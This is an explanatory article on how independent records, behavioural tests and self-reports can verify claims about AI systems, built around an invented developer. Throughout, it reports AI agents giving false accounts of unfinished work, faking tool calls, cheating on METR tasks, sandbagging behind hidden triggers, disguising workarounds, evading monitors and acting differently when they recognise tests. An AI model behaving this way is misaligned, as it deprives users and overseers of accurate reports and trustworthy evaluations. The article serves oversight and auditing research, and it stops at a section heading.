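# Independent records of computation as evidence about AI systems, compared with behavioural tests and self-report

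## Three kinds of evidence about an AI system

Independent records of computation are stored data about what a computer did that can be checked later and that the party under scrutiny could not have written or altered unnoticed. They matter for AI because much of what outsiders want to know about a system depends on what happens inside machines that the developer controls. This includes which model is running, what went into its training, and whether a safeguard was on.

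People who assess AI systems have mostly relied on self-reports and behavioural evaluations rather than independent records. A self-report is a statement about the system by its developer or by the model itself, such as a published safety document or the answer to "Which model are you?" In a behavioural evaluation, someone gives the system chosen inputs and judges what it does. Independent records include sealed logs of an agent's actions, signed statements from hardware, copies of network traffic and measurements of power use. The value of each kind of evidence depends heavily on the claim being assessed.

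### One question, checked three ways

A customer pays to use a named language model over the internet and gets text back. The provider could save money by secretly answering with a smaller model, or with a quantized copy of the named one, in which the model's numbers are rounded to lower precision to save memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a customer might detect this.

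Asking the model is the easiest check. In one study, researchers asked several open models and their quantized copies identity questions, repeating each question 500 times. The models named their family and their maker, but direct questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. A hidden instruction to pose as Meta's LLaMA also made three models from other companies much harder to identify.

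Testing the outputs was little better at detecting quantization. Classifiers trained to separate a model's text from that of its quantized copy scored between 48 and 52 per cent, where chance would give 50. A statistical comparison of batches of outputs had more success with larger models. But when the provider mixed the two sources, with a fifth of the answers coming from the quantized copy, the test detected the substitution only about 5 per cent of the time, the same as its false positive rate.

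Those results date from April 2025. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) has since introduced a new output test, tried it against quantization, fine-tuning and outright replacement, and run it on three major commercial services. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still rates methods that rely on output alone as often fragile under realistic substitution. Output tests can probably catch a careless provider, but a determined one has ways to evade them.

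An independent record comes from the machine that runs the model. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor isolated from the machine's owner, and it can issue an attestation, a signed statement of what software and settings the machine has loaded. The customer compares that statement with a published fingerprint of the right model, which a quantized copy would not match. In a trial with a small model on one NVIDIA H100 chip, Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15 per cent with a single request. But the provider has to install suitable hardware and agree to offer the statements, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

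### Five claims by an invented developer

Larkfield, an invented company, sells access to a language model and to an agent, a version of the model that acts through tools such as a web browser and a command line. An outside laboratory tested the model in March. Larkfield now makes five claims:

- **(A)** The model it serves is the model that the laboratory tested.
- **(B)** A safety filter ran on every request.
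- **(C)** No undeclared training took place.
- **(D)** The agent did only what it reported.
- **(E)** The model would behave the same when unobserved.

These claims differ in what evidence could settle them. Claim A is about which file is on a server, which is about as easy to check as anything in computing. Claims B and C contain the words "every" and "no", so even a million genuine records of filtered requests would not rule out one unfiltered request. Claim D is about whether the agent's account of itself matches its actions, so that account cannot be used to check the claim. Claim E is about what the model would do in circumstances that may never have arisen. No record of past computing contains that answer, and behavioural tests are less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

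### What makes a record good evidence

Larkfield could answer claim D by handing over its own log of the agent's actions. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a log to an aircraft crew's logbook. The crew may keep it honestly and carefully, and erasures may show, but a reader who distrusts the crew has little reason to trust the logbook. A flight data recorder comes sealed from its manufacturer and runs throughout the flight, and an independent investigator opens it afterwards. Sokolov's scheme uses both kinds of record, because only the logbook shows who authorised an action and for what purpose.

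A record's value as evidence depends on who generates it and who holds it. If Larkfield's ordinary software writes "filter on" beside each request, that log entry is a self-report. The software could keep producing validly signed entries after someone swapped the model or disabled the filter. Even a sensor that Larkfield cannot influence is of limited use if Larkfield keeps the only copy of its readings, because it could discard unfavourable ones.

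A good record must also be tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected, and fresh, because a genuine statement from March about a server's software is not evidence about June. The usual way to ensure freshness is a nonce, a random number that the checking party sends and the machine must include in its signed reply, so that an old reply cannot be reused. Sokolov tested this on a software emulation of a security chip. An old statement replayed against a new nonce failed the check, and a change to a value standing in for the model's fingerprint was also detected. Because the chip was emulated, the trial shows that the procedure works as designed, but not how well real hardware resists attack.

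Completeness, meaning that nothing relevant is missing, is the hardest property to get. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in incident reporting. A developer that publishes some of its failures shows that it finds and admits failures, but it needs some further mechanism to show that it has published all of them. For claim C, the candidate mechanism is accounting. If a checker knows how much computing Larkfield's chips could have done, and can match nearly all of it to documented work, little is left over for a hidden training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed chip-side design that would support negative claims in this way.

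A record can have all these properties and still measure the wrong thing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes the inspector has an error-free meter that nobody can forge. It must still assume separately that the computation the operator declared really ran, because a power meter cannot confirm this.

### Hashes, signatures, chains and commitments

Most of these records depend on a few cryptographic tools. A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from any piece of data. SHA-256, a common procedure, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

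A Merkle tree combines the hashes of single items into further hashes until one "root" hash represents the whole collection. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies this to a training set. Flipping the label on one example changes the root, so a trainer who checks the root before loading the data will notice the change. Showing that an example belongs to a set of a million takes only about 20 hashes.

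A **digital signature** ties data to a key. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses one for a claim like B. A publicly known program containing the safety filter runs around the developer's private agent, and for each request the hardware signs a statement that includes a hash of the request and the response. If anyone alters a word of the response, the check fails. A valid signature shows which key signed the data. If Larkfield's everyday software holds the key, the signature shows that the entry came from Larkfield but not what Larkfield was running, so attestation keeps the key in hardware.

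A **hash chain** protects the order and content of a log. Each entry's hash takes in the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here H is the hash procedure, eₙ is the new entry and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. Suppose that Larkfield's agent opens a file, sends an email and closes the file. Deleting the email from the log changes the next hash and every one after it. Larkfield could recompute the chain from that point on, so the deletion can be detected only if someone outside the company already has the latest hash. A chain also does not show that its entries are accurate. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a chained ledger of training steps, with the documents used at each step and a fingerprint of the resulting model, but acknowledges that checking the ledger does not establish that the training ran correctly.

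A **commitment** is a hash handed over in advance. In March, Larkfield hashes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and gives the hash to the laboratory. In June, an inspector hashes the weights on one of Larkfield's servers. If the two hashes match, claim A holds for that server at that moment, and the laboratory never had to keep a copy of the weights. If the data is short or guessable, the committing party adds a long random number before hashing so that an outsider can't identify the data by hashing each possibility. *OVIG* (2026) uses Merkle roots as commitments. The roots go on a public ledger while the model checkpoints and training data stay private, and a checker can later ask to see single items.

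Whoever makes the commitment has to choose how much data each hash covers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers a checker who stores hashes of a cluster's network traffic, picks one, and asks the operator to produce the matching record. One hash for a month of traffic would take almost no storage, but checking it would require a month of recomputation. Training runs raise a similar difficulty because they involve a great many steps on very large models. *Training Witnesses* (2026) finds that a naive commitment at every step would make the record prohibitively long and slow to check, and proposes different fingerprints for the model's parameters and its training data.

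### Provers and verifiers

In the literature, the party that makes a claim about its computing is the **prover**, and the party that checks the claim is the **verifier**. Larkfield is a prover. Its verifier might be a customer, an auditor or a regulator. Under a treaty, a state could be both a prover and a verifier at once.

The design depends heavily on how the prover would cheat. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes a "covert adversary", who will break a rule when doing so benefits them, but only if they can still appear compliant. Random inspections with a high chance of detection may be enough against such a prover. If the prover does not mind getting caught, the problem is one of enforcement, which better records will not solve.

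Much of this work began with a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, which came out of a workshop held the year before. They urged developers to move from statements of principle to verifiable claims, meaning claims that could be false and that evidence can make more or less likely. They complained, among other things, that AI systems lacked traceable logs of their design and operation, and they cited flight recorders as a precedent. Shavit turned this idea into a design for monitoring large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory, and developers would keep a record of each run detailed enough to reproduce it. Inspectors would then sample chips and check that the saved weights matched the records. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. Inspectors would establish that a forbidden run had not happened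 partly by establishing what the chips were doing instead.

A small research literature on such proposals developed between 2023 and 2025, with several broad overviews appearing in 2025. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveyed ways for hardware to report on training, how a cluster is set up and where a chip is located. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted only a handful of papers since 2023 explicitly about verifying frontier AI, and cautioned that many of the necessary technologies did not exist yet or had not faced a serious attack.

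The time and storage that records of computation require remain an obstacle. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later recomputes a sample of them in trusted hardware. The system slows training by 11 to 36 per cent, and for a model of 14 billion parameters it stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples.

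Auditors have begun to grade their conclusions by the evidence behind them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors test the system from outside and largely trust the company's statements, so they would miss deliberate concealment. The highest level adds tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation, and aims to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. In January 2026, the group thought that the lowest level was already achievable and that the highest could be reached by late 2027 with significant investment soon.

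### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues usefully divide the verifier's task into two parts. The verifier checks whether the declared training and use of models took place as described and whether they comply with the rules, since an honest declaration can still describe a violation. The verifier also looks for what the prover may have left out, which could be undeclared work in a known data centre or an entire data centre the verifier doesn't know about. If every check comes out clean, no large violation can remain. But a single weak check undermines the whole process, because a prover intent on cheating will do it where detection is least likely.

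The scheme covers computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, so a brief lapse in Larkfield's filter or a stray command from its agent would fall far below the scheme's threshold. The division still applies, however. Claims A and B concern whether a declaration is accurate. Claim D concerns that too, and also whether the agent's report leaves anything out. Claim E concerns a property of the model, which someone has to test once the model's identity is settled. Claim C concerns only undeclared computing. Even if Larkfield documented each of its declared training runs flawlessly, the verifier would still need some way to rule out a second cluster in another building.

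## What models and developers say about themselves

Self-reports are very easy to obtain, but some are far easier to check than others. A checker can compare an agent's account of its actions with the traces those actions left in files, databases and sent messages. There is no comparable external record for checking an account of the model's reasons or internal processes.

### What the model did

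Agents usually finish a job with a short written report, and many users read little else. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described online. In 10.3 per cent of these user reports, the agent gave a false account of its own actions, and in 3.1 per cent it misdescribed its tools or abilities. One user discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed it.

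In April 2025 the research group Transluce published an investigation of truthfulness in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. It is one of several studies that confirmed cases of models claiming to have taken actions they never took. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that, during training, rewarded attempts that looked successful. Such graders give a model no reward for admitting that it skipped part of the task.

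Smyth and colleagues built a test, OverclaimBench, that compares agents' reports with records of their work. They gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and saved every tool call and result. They counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it reached the model. By this generous standard, agents touched every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. In the 774 incomplete runs, the agent disclosed the gap in 152, didn't mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. About 80 per cent of the reports on incomplete runs therefore misled the user.

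The researchers had planted defects in the files, and runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for runs that accessed every file. Requiring the agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of files read, but most reports on unfinished reviews were still misleading. Misleading reports would probably be less common on easier work, because the five scenarios required unusually thorough reading and simpler collections of files had not reliably produced the behaviour.

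Reports from ordinary work are often wrong too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of those sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of the reports. In one session, an agent added database code and said that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine was discarding every command in it. A log of edits would have confirmed that the agent added the code, but only a record of what the database did afterwards could have shown that the tables were still missing.

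Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents made and then withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. For 56 of these, the surviving records were too incomplete to establish what state the work had been in.

Someone also has to read the records properly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database they were meant to change. In simulated airline and retail customer service, agents falsely announced success in nearly half of their failed tasks. Advani then had five language models judge from the transcripts whether the agent had finished the task. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, largely because confident closing language swayed them. In a telecom setting, where a simulated user could check the result independently, agents falsely announced success in only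 3 per cent of failed tasks. This is encouraging, but one setting is not enough to establish that the checking caused the difference.

To check claim D, a verifier would want records from the systems that Larkfield's agent acted on, and a transcript that the agent could not write to. The second condition matters in practice because, as Smyth and colleagues note, OpenAI agents faked tool calls in some of their transcripts during the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Larkfield may still be able to alter a transcript that its agent cannot.

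Newer models may report their work more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks that OpenAI had selected to elicit dishonesty, Sol's final reports were misleading about four times as often as Astra's. But OpenAI had already tried to fix this problem after o3, by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94 per cent of their incomplete runs, though the study did not test Astra.

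### Why the model did it

Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Transcripts often store this text, so it is a record in one sense, and a hash chain could show that nobody altered it later. But the record shows only that the model produced those words. It doesn't show whether they describe what led to the answer, so on that question the text is a self-report like any other.

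Researchers call reasoning text faithful if its steps match the process that actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that this process is hard to read directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in behaviour. In a common test, they ask a model a question with and without a hint that favours one answer. If the hint shifts the answers and the reasoning text never mentions it, the text has omitted something that affected the answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used hidden hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Smyth and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that explanations can omit what drove an answer.

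Planted hints are somewhat artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found unfaithful reasoning without them. One warning sign is that a model argues for the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert mistakes. If none of these changes affects the answer, the model was probably not relying on the written reasoning.

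Repeated runs of a hint test can show that a hint changes how often a model picks an answer, but not that the hint decided the answer on a particular occasion. If a customer wants to know why Larkfield's agent deleted a particular file last Tuesday, such tests can show only how far to trust the agent's explanations in general.

For safety work, it may be enough that a model's reasoning is monitorable, a looser standard that measures how well a reader, usually another model, can infer relevant facts about the model's behaviour from its reasoning text. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. The system card attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning text, which was sometimes nearly empty and left out evidence the monitor needed.

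The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length. In one set of health questions, a change that OpenAI had introduced shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning text on grounds that appeared independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers in that set acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate. In separate tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

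Future models may also write out less of their reasoning. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed. They were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

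A model's own text is often the best available evidence about its motives. A model that deliberately does badly on a test may take the same actions as one that lacks the ability, in which case a log of their actions would not show the difference. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning text did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. The text also takes little effort to read. An incriminating passage is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the model is innocent.

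### What the model is

The models that Cai and colleagues questioned could rarely state their own size or precision. Even a correct answer may be weak evidence, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A self-description should be grounded, meaning that it would change if the fact it describes were different. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because training taught it to say so. If Larkfield quantized its model, the model would probably still describe itself the same way.

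In experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at the company, tested whether models can give grounded reports of their inner states. Lindsey derived a pattern for a concept such as "all caps" from a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The pattern was the difference between the activations for text in capitals and those for a control text. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, sometimes added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

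Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time when the injection was at the most suitable layer and strength. In the "all caps" case, the model reported something related to loudness or shouting before the injection had affected its written output, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words. Lindsey nevertheless describes the ability as highly unreliable. The model may have made up the details it added, such as a remark that the thought was "overly intense".

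In another experiment, on intentions, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation, and the model afterwards said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. This shows that the model's report depended on a real internal state, and that someone with access to that state can cause a false report.

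Later work has both supported and narrowed these findings. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection result in large open models but found that the models often could not identify the concept. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", which suggests that the models can detect a disturbance without identifying its content. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms, and concluded that the ability comes largely from post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Lindsey belongs to that group, so its results are not independent confirmation.

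*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts, including some not seen in training. If a developer can train a model to give such reports, it could presumably also train one to give misleading reports.

### Activations as records

In the injection experiments, researchers can score a model's self-report because they know what they injected. In ordinary use nothing is injected, but a developer can still store the activations. These record the computation more directly than reasoning text does, because the model computes its words from them. However, the activations are unlabelled. The "all caps" pattern got its name from the texts Lindsey chose to compare, and the same numbers might also represent loudness or emphasis.

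Suppose Larkfield's model adds 47 and 38 and explains that it added 7 and 8, wrote down the 5 and carried the 1. The activations might instead show one group of numbers tracking the rough size of the total and another tracking its last digit, with no carrying. To establish this, a researcher would have to work out what each group represents, alter it, and check that the answer changed as predicted. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe the mechanisms they use for calculations.

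Two competent researchers could agree on every stored number here but interpret the numbers differently. If Larkfield supplied the file, they would first need to check that it came from the real run, for example by recomputing it with the same weights and input.

A model that reliably told the truth about itself would make some of this work unnecessary. In November 2025, Anthropic considered the value of a "truth serum" that would let a developer turn a model into an honest version of itself and use that version to audit the original before release. Fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and using prompts that encourage honesty worked best in Anthropic's tests. But an honest model can report only the information it has, and the introspection results suggest that models have rather little information about their own workings.

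### What developers say

Developers have inside knowledge, and they can lose customers or face legal action if they make false statements. In June 2025, after OpenAI cut the price of o3, its research manager Ted Sanders wrote that the company had not quantized the model and that the weights were the same, in a statement quoted on Willison's blog (2025). Sanders added that OpenAI never silently changes the models it sells through its programming interface, apart from one named exception. This is a real company's version of claim A. It deserves more weight than a general assurance of quality because it is specific enough to be proved false and came from someone well placed to know, but customers still had to take it on trust.

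Developers sometimes publish facts that reflect badly on them. OpenAI's announcement about a change in Astra's monitorability is credible partly because the company had no obvious commercial reason to make it and few outsiders could have measured the change.

A developer's sincere statements about its model can still be mistaken. Less than three weeks after publishing the system card for Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. It also expanded the section on alignment to make clear that finding no failures in its tests did not show that the model would be reliable in other settings. OpenAI was right to correct the document openly, but readers of the first version had little chance of spotting the misconfiguration.

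Some of the card's assurances rest on evidence that only OpenAI holds. For example, the company is "fairly confident" that grading during training put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning text. This matters because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to write it regardless of what it was doing. An outsider would need detailed training records to check. Larkfield's claims B and C have the same weakness if they rest only on a published statement. The employee who signs it may sincerely but mistakenly believe that the filter never failed, or may not know about another team's training run.

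Outside testers can fill some of these gaps, but they depend on the developer for access. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for strategic deception, had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning text for two of them. It had no access to Sol's reasoning text, so it compared Astra with an older model. Apollo cautioned that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often showed that it recognised the tests. The system card describes the version Apollo tested as near-final and representative. Whether that version matched the model OpenAI released is another instance of claim A, and the card gives no evidence for it beyond OpenAI's own statement.

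## What behavioural tests can show

An outside laboratory can check Larkfield's safety filter without relying on anyone's account of it. It can send requests that the filter should block and count how many get through. As in every behavioural evaluation, the laboratory must then infer from the requests it sent how the filter would handle all the others.

Much of this work is now automated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an audit of about 3,200 sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model puts the model being tested into a scenario, plays the user, and supplies tools or simulates their results. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen traits, such as deceiving the user. The scenarios come from a mostly handwritten list of about 1,600, and many give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic therefore warns that the scores are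 hard to interpret in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing models. The scores don't estimate how often Opus 5 would deceive an ordinary customer.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the laboratory sends Larkfield 3,000 harmful requests and the filter blocks them all. If the filter's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

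(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one failure in 1,000. If Larkfield receives a million harmful requests a year, a thousand could get through without contradicting the test. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials, and no number of trials would lower it to zero. Testing alone therefore cannot establish Claim B, that the filter ran on every request.

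Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, it requires independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. AI tests often don't meet these conditions. Anthropic's audit runs each scenario twice, and if the result depends mostly on the scenario, 3,200 sessions contain little more information than 1,600. The probability may not be constant either. If Larkfield's filter lets everything through when its servers are overloaded, a laboratory that tests only on quiet nights won't see this.

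The bound also applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. If the laboratory wrote all its requests in English, the result gives no bound for requests in Hindi. Someone who rephrases a request until the filter lets it through is not sampling at random, so the failure rate on ordinary requests gives Larkfield little basis for estimating how long that person would need.

A bound of 3/n also leaves out everything known before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compare it with Bayesian methods, which combine the tr results with earlier information. They consider such information especially valuable when a test finds no failures, and caution that quoting the upper bound to be conservative may backfire. If years of good data put a filter's failure rate near one in 100,000, 3,000 clean trials are no reason to plan for a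 rate of one in 1,000. For a new AI system, though, the earlier information may be mostly the developer's own statements.

### Ability and elicitation

A capability test measures whether a system can do something. A single genuine success shows that it can, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have needed a clearer prompt, better tools or more time. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Since nobody can be sure of having elicited everything, a capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

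The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how well Claude models could tell real conversations from synthetic copies. In results reproduced in Anthropic's Opus 5 card, AISI explains that every model's score rose because AISI had switched to prompts that elicited the ability better. The earlier scores had therefore understated what the models could do.

A success can also mislead, if the model achieved it in a way the tester did not intend. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that it completes half the time. On one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.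 METR counts a score as cheating if the model gained it by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
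|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

More data would not settle which row is right. Counting the attempts as failures understates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models on software and research tasks. Testers also have to notice the cheating before they can decide how to count it, which usually means reading transcripts.

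Anthropic has faced the same choice on a smaller scale. After publishing results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark for agents that search the web, Anthropic found more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. It marked three wrong in one set of results. In another, it removed the leaks and reran 11 problems, and the model still got eight right. Marking all 11 wrong would have understated the model's ability, but rerunning problems takes more work and is possible only if the tester can find and close the leak.

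### Models that hide what they can do

Elicitation is much harder if the model conceals its ability during a test, which is called sandbagging. This matters most in tests of dangerous skills, where a low score may lead a developer to release a model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at AISI, with colleagues at FAR.AI and Anthropic, staged a contest to find out whether testers could detect sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless their input contained a hidden trigger. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five.

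The red team trained its two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a real but much weaker model. In one question, Cedar had to count someone's musical instruments from a list that included five trombones. It correctly answered 11 when its trigger was present, but without the trigger it counted the trombones as one instrument and answered 8, which looked like an ordinary mistake. The red team also gave some of the models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to attract false suspicion.

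In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, worse than guessing. It suspected all three honest models. Cedar was a sandbagger, but the team wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

In the second phase the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. When the team trained Cedar on a single correct demonstration, its scores jumped, and the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent. Even so, by the end the team had classified only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to try the method on the hacking task where Oak underperformed, and later analysis suggested that this would probably have exposed Oak.

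Training on one demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters to a tester who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after training is the one to use. Taylor and colleagues caution that full performance may be harder to restore in models that sandbag because of their own goals than in models trained to respond to a trigger. The contest cannot give a general detection rate because it involved only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team.

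Developers' routine checks are lighter than this. For Opus 5, Anthropic had a model grade 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for signs of sandbagging or other odd behaviour. The grader flagged 18. In 16 of those, Opus 5 had found a way to score higher but declined to use it because that would be gaming the test. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected its results. This is modest reassurance, since people who read Cedar's transcripts closely failed to catch its sandbagging. But the red team had built this behaviour into Cedar directly, so Cedar didn't need to reason about it. A current model that decided for itself to do badly might well leave a trace of that decision in its reasoning text.

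### Tests that a model recognises

Claim E, that Larkfield's model would behave the same when unobserved, is about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A propensity test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 3,000 trials without a failure bound its failure rate only in tests it recognises, and more trials of the same kind would not change that.

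Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning text that it may be in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. The count is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

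Li and colleagues measured directly how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored that company's older ones. Scores also depended on the questions asked. Using one fixed set for every model lowered some by as much as 0.08. Because the researchers asked the models outright, they treat the results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly.

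How often a model mentions being tested can differ widely from how well it can recognise a test. When AISI tested Opus 5, the model mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8 per cent of runs in one evaluation and 2.8 per cent in another. AISI attributes these low figures mainly to its new methods for making tests realistic. Yet when AISI showed Opus 5 a real conversation beside a synthetic copy, the model correctly identified which was which 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.7. In its own audit, Anthropic found that Opus 5 mentioned testing less than earlier models did, but Anthropic could not explain why. Sonnet 5, released weeks before, had mentioned it significantly more than its predecessors, as Anthropic reported in June. A fall in such remarks does not show that a model has become less aware of being tested.

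Activations can provide evidence of what a model leaves out of its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for all six models it studied, a simple classifier could use activations to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short written descriptions. In one session, the model was auditing expenses, and nobody had mentioned a grader. It noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice and wrote in its reasoning that it would point out the overlap. The tool's descriptions at that moment included "the grader likely won't care", and the final report counted the receipt twice without comment. These descriptions are another model's interpretation of the activations, so they can be wrong, and the activations came from an earlier version of Opus 5.

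More recent figures from this method are higher. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figures were 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The complaint in the post's title is fair, because the figures give hardly any information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

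### Whether recognition changes behaviour

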